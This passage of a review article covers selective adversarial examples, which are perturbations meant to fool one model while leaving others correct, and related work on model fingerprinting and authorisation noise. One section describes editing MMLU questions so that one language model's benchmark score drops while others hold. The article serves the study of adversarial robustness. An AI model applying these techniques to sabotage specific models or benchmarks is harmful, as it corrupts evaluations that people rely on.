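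Khan and colleagues tried every way of dividing four MNIST networks into attacked and protected ones. The networks had the same design, training data and training procedure, and differed only in their random initial weights. For each of 25 images of a zero, the attack made the attacked networks classify the image as a 9 while the protected ones still classified it as a 0. The attack also worked when each attacked network had its own randomly chosen wrong label as the target.

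For one of these images, the paper gives the total change over all pixels. An ordinary attack on one network needed a change of 29.45. Fooling one network while protecting another needed 33.53, and protecting three needed 37.96, 29% more than the ordinary attack. Fooling all four took only 31.02. Either the similarity of the models or an imperfect search, the explanations given earlier, could account for this.

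### Models that the attacker does not have

In the grey-box tests, the objective uses a shadow model, which is a copy that the attacker trains, in place of the protected model. In the next table, the attacked model is always ResNet50, whose weights the attacker has, and the protected model is VGG16. The attack still fooled ResNet50 at least 95.5% of the time in every case.

| Model used in the protective term | VGG16 fooled, CIFAR-10 | VGG16 fooled, ImageNet |
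|---|---|---|
| None (plain attack) | 74.8% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 itself | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| A copy with the same design | 5.8% | 26.3% |
| VGG11 and VGG19 | 20.0% | 32.9% |
| VGG19 | 30.7% | 37.7% |
| VGG11 | 41.8% | 39.9% |

On CIFAR-10, a copy with the same design gives most of the protection. On ImageNet, such a copy only halves the rate at which the attack fools VGG16, and models from the same family help little. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of ImageNet models, which they say makes a copy differ more from the original. As noted earlier, the copies may also have had an unfair advantage.

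Wang and colleagues report 5.26% as their best grey-box rate, for a protected ResNet50 and an attacked DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10, but their table lists a lower rate, 2.99%, for the same protected model with VGG16 as the attacked one. The best rate on ImageNet was 20.6%. Some of the ImageNet comparisons are also doubtful, because a plain attack on ResNet50 fools DenseNet121 81.5% of the time in the grey-box results but 51.3% in the white-box results. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

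In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) got much better protection by using more copies. He attacked a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and protected ten others, trained from different random initial weights. At each of ten steps, the attack lowered the first network's loss for a chosen wrong label and the other ten networks' average loss for the true label. He then tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet18 that he had not used in the attack.

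| Budget | Attack | Attacked model gives the chosen label | New model gives the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in the max norm | Plain PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| 8/255 in the max norm | Ten protected models | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| 2.5 in straight-line distance | Plain PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| 2.5 in straight-line distance | Ten protected models | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The first budget is a quarter of the one that Wang and colleagues used, so a selective attack doesn't need a very large perturbation. But Nakkiran counts a transfer only when the new model gives the chosen label. If the chosen label is "frog" and the new model labels a dog as a cat, the example counts as a failure to transfer even though the model is wrong. His rates may therefore understate how often the new model erred, and they are not directly comparable with the untargeted rates in the previous table. He also didn't test a new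 model with a different design.

Linear classifiers show why protecting ten models could also protect an eleventh. Suppose there are many classifiers, with a 60° angle between any two weight vectors and every margin starting at 1, and an attacker wants to lower one classifier's margin to −2.

| Number of margins the attacker keeps at 1 | Length of the perturbation | Margin of a classifier absent from the objective |
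|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 3.46 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 4.06 | 0.75 |

Each weight vector here has a part common to all the classifiers and a part specific to its own classifier. Protecting a single classifier removes some of the common part from the perturbation. When the attacker protects ten classifiers, the specific parts largely average out, so the attacker can remove almost all of the common part. This also protects any other classifier that shares the common part. A classifier with a different common part, such as one of another design, would get less protection.

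Khan and colleagues found no such benefit when they protected only one network. A third MNIST network gave the true label an average probability of 0.778 on their selective examples and 0.843 on ordinary examples built on one network. It therefore did slightly worse when the attacker was protecting another network, whereas the linear example predicts a small improvement. However, the two attacks used different cost functions, and the selective one may have needed larger perturbations, as it did for the image described earlier. An average probability also doesn't show how many examples fooled the third network.

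### With queries only

The black-box method of Wang and colleagues, which trains a classifier to predict which models a perturbation will fool, gives weaker results both in fooling the attacked model and in not fooling the protected one. The attacker built examples on ResNet50 to fool DenseNet121 but not VGG16. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the method fooled DenseNet121 52.9% of the time and VGG16 14.6%, compared with 80.8% and 79.3% for plain examples. Over ten ImageNet classes, the averages were 50.8% and 20.4%, compared with 54.5% and 54.7% for plain examples. The paper's best reported result, 12%, is for a single CIFAR-10 class.

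These rates show that the method beats random trial and error on CIFAR-10, at least per sample. VGG16 classified only 20.7% of the plain examples correctly, so at most 20.7% of them were selective. With the method, at least 38.3% were selective, because DenseNet121's error rate was 38.3 percentage points higher than VGG16's. On ImageNet, up to 45.3% of the plain examples could have been selective, compared with at least 30.4% of those made with the method, so the averages alone don't show whether the method helped.

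### What a network learns from examples that don't transfer

Nakkiran used his examples to repeat the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues gave all images of a class the same wrong label. He perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image towards the next class in the list and labelled it as that class. A new network trained on these images will give normal images their true label if it learns from the perturbations, and the label of the next class if it learns from the visible content.

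When trained on plain PGD examples made under the max norm, the new network gave normal test images their true label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4% of the time, so it had learned something from both the perturbations and the visible content. When trained on Nakkiran's examples, it gave the true label only 2.5% of the time, well below the 10% expected from guessing, and the shifted label 75.9% of the time. It had evidently learned from the visible content and almost nothing useful from the perturbations. Results under the Euclidean norm were similar, with true labels falling from 33.2% to 2.8%.

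Nakkiran concludes that some adversarial examples are bugs, quirks of one classifier that don't reflect the data. He thinks standard PGD finds features, but that bugs are plentiful too. He also shows how a bug can arise without any fragile pattern in the data. The images in his toy dataset are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A linear classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a ResNet18 that had fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, wrong labels included, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had overfitted. He did not test whether these errors transfer.

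Replying for the features side in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that bugs exist. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so fixing bugs will not be enough to make models robust. They also argue that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between features and transfer, because a network could learn nothing from the perturbations that stopped transferring. When they added his dataset to their earlier plot of transfer against how well networks learn from perturbed images, it fell on the trend line.

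That agreement is useful evidence because Nakkiran changed the perturbations, whereas the earlier points came from different network designs. But it is only one more point on a plot of five. Engstrom and colleagues also say that networks in their version of the experiment learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content. Nakkiran's PGD runs show the same under the straight-line budget (33.2% true labels against 27.3% shifted ones) but not under the max norm, so which source the networks learn more from depends on the attack.

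Nakkiran's dataset is also evidence against a rival explanation. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace's comment on the original paper, proposed that the new network learns by copying the old one, because the old network's answers supply the labels. If enough consistent answers were sufficient, Nakkiran's images should have worked too, since the attacked network gave nearly all of them the assigned label.

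### Nearly identical models

*A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani et al., 2022) tested whether selective attacks work when the two models are almost the same. The attacks were designed to fool compressed versions of ImageNet networks but not the originals. Some compressed versions stored their weights as 8-bit integers (quantization), and others had their least important weights set to zero (pruning). The original ResNet50 was 72.1% accurate and its quantized version 70.1%, and the two disagreed on about 8% of ordinary images.

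The attack, called DIVA, raises the compressed model's loss while lowering the original's. Hao and colleagues count a success only when the compressed model is wrong and the original right on the same sample. Across three network designs, DIVA succeeded on 92.3% to 97% of images for quantized models and 98% to 100% for pruned ones. It was at most 3.6% worse than PGD at fooling the compressed model when the original's output was ignored.

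Even two versions of one network have adversarial regions that differ enough for an attacker to exploit. Fooling one of two linear models just 10° apart took a large perturbation only when the attacker kept the other model's margin unchanged, which DIVA doesn't have to do. An attacker with both sets of weights can search for any input where small rounding errors add up to a different answer.

The attack succeeded less often when the attacker had less access. When the attacker had only the quantized model, Hao and colleagues trained a full-precision substitute to imitate it and protected the substitute. The success rate was 71.1% to 96.2%, and it fell to 30.3% to 77.2% when they used substitutes for both models. Wang and colleagues had warned that shadow models are of little use when the attacked and protected models come from the same training procedure. Hao and colleagues' attack may have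 done better because the two models differ in a known way, their precision. The substitute has the original's precision, so finding samples on which it and the quantized model disagree may expose the quantized model's rounding errors.

### Language models

The only experiment here on language models was also the least successful. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues edited questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to lower one model's score without changing the scores of two others. They used 285 questions and three open models, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their attacks included BAE, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which changes individual characters. To make the attacks selective, they added a check for edits that make the attacked model answer incorrectly while both protected models still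 answer correctly.

With BAE and this check, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, Qwen's stayed at 74% and Llama's rose from 69% to 71%. Without the check, Mistral's fell to 47%, Qwen's to 68% and Llama's to 64%. The check protected the other models without weakening the attack on Mistral. But that attack was already weak, since Mistral kept more than three-quarters of its original accuracy. An image attack can adjust thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts, whereas a text attack has to choose among whole words or characters and preserve the question's meaning.

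Dubrovsky and colleagues write that, without the check, the drops in the attacked and protected models rarely differed by more than five percentage points, but their table shows a difference of at least six points in every case. The ordinary attacks were therefore already somewhat selective. Several results with the check come from the college chemistry questions alone, but the paper compares them with scores on all 285 questions, so the drops it reports for those cases are unreliable.

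The attack could also target one model within a family. With the check, BAE lowered the score of the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 from 69% to 59%, while the one- and three-billion-parameter versions stayed within a point of their original scores. The plain attack had lowered the largest model's score by 17 points, so in this case protecting the other models made the attack weaker.

In another experiment, Dubrovsky and colleagues had a language model rewrite whole questions and trained it to prefer rewrites that fooled only Qwen2.5-7B. After three rounds of training, the rewrites lowered Qwen's accuracy by ten points, to 71%. They say the protected models changed by at most two points, but their table shows Llama down by four after the second round. Raising only Qwen's score was harder, and a five-point gain for Qwen came with a 16-point loss for Llama. All the protected models in these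 experiments were used in the search, so the results don't show whether the attacks would also fool a language model that wasn't.

### Compressed and resized samples

Images are often compressed or resized before they reach a model, but Wang and colleagues, Nakkiran, and Khan and colleagues did not test whether their examples stay selective after these changes. Hao and colleagues' experiments use compressed models, not compressed images.

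Linear models suggest that the outcome would depend on what the processing removes. If it shrinks the whole perturbation evenly, the sample moves straight back towards the original image. A linear protected model that classifies both images correctly also classifies every point between them correctly, so only the attack on the other model can fail. But a selective perturbation is in effect a plain attack plus a correction that keeps the protected model from being fooled. If compression removed mostly the correction, what remained could fool both models. With deep networks, the sample may also lie in a narrow gap between the two models' decision boundaries, where even a small shift could change either model's answer.

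### Does selective success imply a shared centre?

A selective example proves that some point within the budget is in the attacked model's adversarial region and outside the protected model's. The success rates that Wang and colleagues report for ResNet50 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 imply that their plain attack fooled both models on at least 74.4% of images and their selective attack fooled only ResNet50 on at least 98.3%. If these rates cover the same images, then for at least 72.7% of them the budget contains some points in both models' adversarial regions and others only in ResNet50's.

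An attacker has to subtract a loss to make an attack selective, but this does not show that ordinary attacks move samples toward a centre that the models share. The two linear classifiers at 60° are a counterexample. With a straight-line budget of 3, an ordinary attack on the first classifier fools both, and a selective attack can fool the first alone. Yet within that budget, the two losses reach their maxima at points that are 3 apart, as far from each other as from the original input, so there is no shared centre.

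The success of a selective attack does not establish that two models have separate adversarial regions, because the same result can occur when the regions overlap. Suppose the regions are balls with the same centre, with a radius of 5 for the first model and 4 for the second. An attack that reaches the centre fools both models, while one that stops between 4 and 5 units from the centre fools only the first.

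The plain attacks in these experiments give more evidence of where ordinary updates go. They transferred 38% to 80% of the time in the white-box tests where Wang and colleagues compared different designs, and 52% or 82% of the time in Nakkiran's tests, depending on the norm. So ordinary attacks on these convolutional networks often end in the overlap, at least with these budgets, though not necessarily near a centre.

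A direct test would attack the protected model separately from the plain and selective versions of the same example, and compare how far each version is from the maximum its attack reaches. If the explanation based on centres is right, the selective version should usually start further away. Wang and colleagues, Nakkiran, and Khan and colleagues report no such distances. For one image, Wang and colleagues used an explanation tool called LIME to show which areas a protected model relied on. The areas were nearly the same for the selective example as for the original image, but quite different for ordinary adversarial examples. This suggests that the protected model was still processing the image normally, though it doesn't show how far the selective example was from any maximum of that model's loss.

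## Evidence from uses that need a sample to work on one model only

Two practical uses depend on inputs that affect one model differently from others. In fingerprinting, a model's owner identifies stolen copies by using inputs that only the original and its copies get wrong. In authorisation, someone alters data so that only one chosen model can still read it. Selective attacks worked best when the attacker had the weights of every model involved, but these two uses have to work on models that nobody could access in advance, so they are a harder test of how specific a sample can be.

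### Points just past one boundary

*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) proposed a fingerprint made of 100 inputs and the labels that the owner's model gives them. The owner sends the inputs to a suspect model and counts how many labels match. The fingerprint needs two conflicting properties: uniqueness, meaning that independently trained models don't match it, and robustness, meaning that a stolen copy still matches after the thief has changed it, for example by fine-tuning (further training) or pruning.

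A point exactly on a decision boundary is specific to the model but fragile, because the slightest change to the weights can flip its label. A point deep inside a class's region keeps its label, but other models are likely to give it the same one. Cao and colleagues therefore look for points a short way past the boundary. If $Z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, they pick two classes $i$ and $j$ and minimise

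$$\max(0,\;Z_i-Z_j+\kappa)\;+\;\max\big(0,\;\max_{t\ne i,j}Z_t-Z_i\big).$$

This is zero when class $j$ leads class $i$ by at least $\kappa$ and no other class scores above $i$. The number $\kappa$ sets how far past the boundary the point lies.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose class $j$'s lead is $\kappa$ plus a random shift with standard deviation 1 in a modified copy, and $\kappa-4$ plus a random shift with standard deviation 2 in an independent model. With $\kappa=0$, copies match 50% of the time and independent models 2%. With $\kappa=2$, the rates are 98% and 16%, which separates the two groups well. With $\kappa=6$, copies almost always match, but so do 84% of independent models.

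The search doesn't limit how much the input changes and can start from random pixels, so these points need not be adversarial examples in the usual sense. This also makes the search fast. It took about 76 seconds to find one point on an ImageNet classifier, compared with 20 minutes for the minimum-size Carlini–Wagner attack.

Cao and colleagues report that their fingerprints recognised modified copies without misidentifying independent models, which included 50 networks with the same design as the owner's on each of two datasets. But every copy they tested started from the owner's weights. A thief can also train a new network from scratch on the stolen model's answers. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, found that IPGuard's points matched on 17.6% of tries with such copies and 16.3% with independent models. Training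 on a model's answers evidently doesn't reproduce its boundary closely enough for IPGuard to tell these copies from independent models. This agrees with the finding that minimum-size attacks hardly transfer even between two stages of one network's training.

### Examples that only copies share

Lukas and colleagues wanted a fingerprint that survives this kind of theft. It has to transfer to copies, including those with new weights and a new design, or the thief escapes. It must not transfer to independent models, or the owner accuses innocent people. They call an adversarial example conferrable if it does both, and score it for a chosen wrong label by

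$$\text{score} = P_{\text{copies}}\,(1-P_{\text{independent}}),$$

where each $P$ is the share of models in that group that give the chosen label.

This is close to a selective attack on a whole family of models, except that independent models don't have to be right, as long as they don't give the chosen label. The product also avoids a weakness of the reversed loss, where a very good result on one model can offset a failure on another. Lukas and colleagues keep only examples that score at least 0.95, so both factors must be at least 0.95.

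To search for such examples, the owner trains 18 copies on the answers of the original model and 18 independent models on the true labels. The attack then raises the copies' average output for a wrong label while lowering that of the independent models. On the models used in the search, the scores were nearly perfect. On five new copies and five new independent models, trained on CIFAR-10, they were much lower:

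| Budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Copies giving the chosen label | Independent models giving it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 0.24 |

Examples that work on copies often work on independent models too, especially when the budget is larger. Nakkiran's examples fooled a new model far less often, at a rate below 1%, but they only had to fool one set of weights. A conferrable example can't rely on the quirks of one set of weights, because copies trained from scratch don't share those quirks. It has to use whatever the copies learned from the original's answers that independent models didn't learn from the true labels. Most of those answers are correct, so there may not be much for it to use.

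Lukas and colleagues also noticed that the examples often involved classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs. An independent model that misclassifies an altered image of a cat is likely to call it a dog anyway, which partly explains the high rates in the third column.

A fingerprint can work even though its individual examples are weak evidence. If 100 examples with the rates in the first row were independent tests, a copy would match about 85 of them, give or take 4, and an independent model about 42, give or take 5. The 63% threshold that Lukas and colleagues set for this budget is far from both. In a test on ten new copies and ten new independent models, their fingerprint separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. AUC is the probability that a random copy matches better than a random independent model, so guessing gives 0.5. IPGuard's AUC was 0.63.

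The fingerprint survived fine-tuning, retraining with other network designs, and pruning that left the copy accurate enough to be worth stealing, even when the thief had the true labels for half of the training data. Adversarial training from scratch removed it. The adversarially trained copies were as accurate as the original on normal images, but at a budget of 0.025 they gave the chosen label only 15% of the time, far below the 75% needed to identify a copy. This resembles the near-total failure of attacks from the standard ResNet-50 on the robust one. A thief could also remove the fingerprint by starting from a network trained on other images and adapting it with CIFAR-10 data. These results show that a copy can learn a model's answers without acquiring its adversarial regions.

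### Choosing fingerprints by testing them

In *IrisFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to improve uniqueness and robustness together. They move each input close to the point where the boundaries of all the classes meet. With ten classes, the owner's model should give the chosen class a probability of 30% and each of the others 7.8%, so the chosen class leads every other class by 22 points even though the input isn't deep inside its region. They argue that this lead protects the label when a thief modifies the model, and that the input's position keeps the label specific to the owner's model.

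They then make several slightly altered versions of each input, each with its own randomly chosen label, and treat five inputs as one fingerprint. Suppose a copy matches each input 85% of the time and an independent model 40% of the time, and the result for one input doesn't affect the results for the others. If at least four of the five inputs must match for the fingerprint to count as matched, the copy passes 84% of the time and the independent model 9%.

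Finally, they test the fingerprints on nine modified copies and nine independent models. They keep the 40 that best separate the two groups relative to the variation within each group, and give each fingerprint its own threshold.

The main test used 120 new copies, made by six kinds of modification, and 120 new independent models. Geng and colleagues measure uniqueness as the share of independent models correctly identified at a fixed rate of missed copies. They measure robustness as the share of copies detected at a fixed rate of independent models wrongly flagged as copies. They plot both rates as curves, on which their method did best, and summarise the trade-off with the AUC. The table gives the AUCs for a ResNet-18.

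| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 0.675 | 0.654 | 0.721 | 0.471 | 0.726 |
| Best of three other methods | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.845 | 0.820 | 0.823 |
| IrisFP | 0.893 | 0.916 | 0.940 | 0.854 | 0.874 |
| IrisFP, adversarially trained copies only | 0.929 | 0.758 | 0.816 | 0.704 | 0.545 |

The conflict is smaller than with earlier methods but remains. An AUC of 0.893 means that in about one in nine comparisons between a copy and an independent model, the independent model looks more like a copy. On Tiny-ImageNet, adversarially trained copies were almost impossible to tell from independent models, even though the nine copies used for selection included adversarially trained ones.

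Placing inputs near the junction of the boundaries, the geometric part of the method, seems to contribute little. On CIFAR-10, inputs placed there but not selected or grouped had an AUC of 0.691, about the same as IPGuard's. Selecting the best inputs raised the AUC to 0.748, grouping them as well raised it to 0.812, and adding individual thresholds raised it to 0.893. The number of models available for selection also mattered. On CIFAR-100, using one copy and one independent model instead of nine of each gave an AUC of 0.792, slightly below that of the best rival. The comparison leaves out conferrable examples, the earlier method that relies most on copies and independent models.

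On CIFAR-10, the rival method ADV-TRA had an AUC of 0.025 for stolen copies that had been adversarially trained, so independent models nearly always matched its fingerprint better than these copies did. On the fingerprint samples, adversarial training had changed the stolen model more than training a new model from scratch would have.

### Ordinary photographs as fingerprints

*FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) argues that identifying a suspect model doesn't require specially made inputs. Even good ImageNet classifiers mislabel 15% to 30% of ordinary photos, and they don't all mislabel the same ones. The owner can record the labels that many known models give to a collection of unmodified photos, then send the suspect model the photo whose answer should rule out the most candidates. After each answer, the owner drops the models that gave that photo a different label and picks the next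 photo in the same way.

Maho and colleagues tried this on more than 1,000 networks, made from 35 pretrained ImageNet models by changes such as pruning, fine-tuning and compressing the input. When the suspect was one of the known networks, fewer than three photos were often enough to identify it. For an unknown variant, they measured how much the suspect's answers revealed about each known model's answers, and by this measure most variants were closest to the model they came from. They also report better detection than two earlier methods.

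Ordinary photos are harder for a thief to recognise and refuse than conferrable examples, although a detector that Lukas and colleagues tried on conferrable examples had an AUC of only 0.67 at small budgets. The bigger limitation is that Maho and colleagues assume a thief who can't train a model from scratch and can retrain one only a little. Their results don't show that photos would identify a copy trained on another model's answers, the case Lukas and colleagues designed conferrable examples for.

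The objection also limits what we can learn about adversarial regions from fingerprinting. If models already differ on unmodified photos, an owner can tell them apart even if they respond to attacks in the same way. The rates for conferrable examples on new models are more informative, because they measure how much adversarial regions differ between copies and independent models.

### Data that only one model can read

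Authorisation reverses the selective attack. The chosen model should still work on the sample, while all the others should fail. As described earlier, *Catch-Only-One* by Wang and colleagues does this with noise that the chosen model's first layer barely responds to, so the method needs no access to the other models.

They find suitable noise with the singular value decomposition, which writes the first layer's matrix as $W=USV^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, and the diagonal of $S$ lists the factor by which the layer stretches or shrinks each one. If a factor is zero, moving the input in that direction doesn't change the layer's output. ResNet-50's first layer turns each patch of 147 numbers into 64, so at least 83 of the 147 directions have a factor of zero.

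For instance, if one layer computes $x_1+x_2$, adding 5 to the first pixel and subtracting 5 from the second leaves its output unchanged. The same change raises the output of a layer that computes $2x_1+x_2$ by 5.

Suppose that $m$ directions have factors of at most $\tau$, and that $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of them. For any $t>0$, the change in the chosen model's first layer satisfies

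$$\|W(x+\delta)-Wx\| < \tau\sqrt{m\sigma^2+t}$$

with probability at least $1-2m\sigma^4/t^2$. This holds because the length of the noise, which the layer multiplies by at most $\tau$, rarely exceeds its average by much. With $m=100$, $\sigma=1$, $t=100$ and $\tau=0.01$, the noise is typically about 10 long, but the output changes by less than 0.14 with probability at least 98%.

The second bound concerns another model, with first layer $W'$. Set aside the $m$ directions to which $W'$ responds least, and let $s'$ be the smallest factor among the rest. The two layers must also be misaligned by at least $\alpha$, which is 1 if some direction in the chosen model's quiet subspace lies entirely among those to which $W'$ responds more. In two dimensions, $\alpha$ is the sine of the angle between the models' directions. Then, for $0<c\le\sqrt{\pi/2}$,

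$$\|W'(x+\delta)-W'x\|-\|W(x+\delta)-Wx\| \;\ge\; c\,\alpha\,s'\sigma-\tau\sqrt{m\sigma^2+t}$$

with probability at least $1-2m\sigma^4/t^2-c\sqrt{2/\pi}$.

This bound can be too weak to guarantee anything. With the same numbers, $\alpha=1$ and $c=0.1$, it holds with probability 90% but is positive only if the factor $s'$ exceeds 1.41, and the average factor is 1.02 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for the transformer ViT-B. The bound is loose because it counts the effect of the noise in only one of its hundred directions. With $\tau=0.001$, a factor of 0.14 would be enough to make the bound positive.

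Both bounds cover only the first layer. To extend them to the final answer, Wang and colleagues assume that the chosen model's later layers don't amplify small changes too much and that the other model's later layers don't cancel large ones. The second assumption is hard to satisfy, since networks learn to discard many differences between images. They also derive a limit on the chosen model's loss of accuracy, but their evidence that the other models fail comes from experiments.

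The first bound also doesn't apply exactly to every design. Noise can be fitted to each of ViT-B's patches because they don't overlap. ResNet-50's patches overlap, so noise that is invisible in one may be visible in the next. For ResNet-50, the exact guarantee covers only a patch-by-patch version of the layer, which the paper also uses to test the authorised model.

### How well it works

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would score 0.1%.

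| Authorised model | Normal images | Altered images | Best of the other four models on the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 80.2% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B | 81.6% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 79.9% | 79.3% | 1.0% |
| MambaVision-T | 82.4% | 81.0% | 5.8% |
| SwinV2-T | 80.9% | 71.7% | 12.9% |

Models with the authorised model's design but different weights scored at most 1.2%. The method also worked on systems that answer questions about images. The authorised InternVL3's score fell from 72.7% to 72.6%, while Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 78.8% to 18.3%.

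The changes are easy to see, and several unauthorised models described an altered photo of a busy street as static or a woven pattern. The noise strength in the table is 20 decibels, on a scale where lower numbers mean more noise. On an ordinary image, that would change each pixel by an average of about 25 brightness steps, but the paper applies the scale to rescaled inputs, so the figures don't convert directly.

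Noise this strong would probably make most models fail whatever its direction, so the first model's success is more surprising than the failures in the last column. That success follows largely from the linear algebra of one layer and doesn't require the models to have learned different representations of the classes.

Ordinary image processing can make the authorised model less accurate on altered images. When Wang and colleagues saved altered CIFAR-10 images as JPEGs of quality 75, the authorised ViT-B's accuracy fell from nearly 99% to 68.4%. Compression changes the noise, presumably moving part of it into directions that the layer responds to. Cropping lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

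### Attempts to remove the noise

Wang and colleagues trained an image-restoration network to recover the original images from the altered ones. It improved the altered images by at most 0.7 decibels, while the same kind of network improved images with ordinary Gaussian noise by 18 to 20 decibels. They also let an attacker retrain a whole network on correctly labelled altered images. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of these networks stayed between 10% and 11.2%, about the level of guessing, even after 30 passes through the data.

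The altered images still contain the information a model needs, because the authorised model performs well on them. A ViT-B with the right first layer would also perform well on them, but ordinary training didn't find such a layer in the retraining experiment.

An attacker could more directly estimate the noisy directions and remove everything along them. In the two-pixel example, replacing both pixels with their average removes the noise, along with any real difference between them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a projection could restore some accuracy for other models, but they report only restoration and retraining attacks. Someone who collects many images altered for the same model might be able to find the noisy directions, because strong noise makes the images vary most along them.

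### What changes without a small budget

When the perturbation must be small, every sample stays close to an image that all the models classify correctly, where the decision boundaries of different models are often close together. Without that limit, the models can differ much more. If a model's first layer maps some direction to zero, moving the input any distance in that direction leaves the model's output unchanged, while other models may misclassify the input after a short distance.

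Conferrable examples became less specific as the perturbation budget grew, but even strong noise in the quiet directions barely affected one model. So size alone doesn't determine whether a change affects many models. Conferrable examples push models towards a wrong class, and models trained on similar data tend to share the patterns that make this work. The noise isn't aimed at any class and depends only on which changes one layer doesn't respond to.

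A selective attacker still needs the gradient of the attacked model, because a little random noise rarely fools an ordinary classifier. The attacker could keep only the part of that gradient that lies in directions that barely affect the protected model. Whether enough of the gradient would remain to fool the attacked model depends on how similar the two models' first layers are, and none of these experiments measures that.
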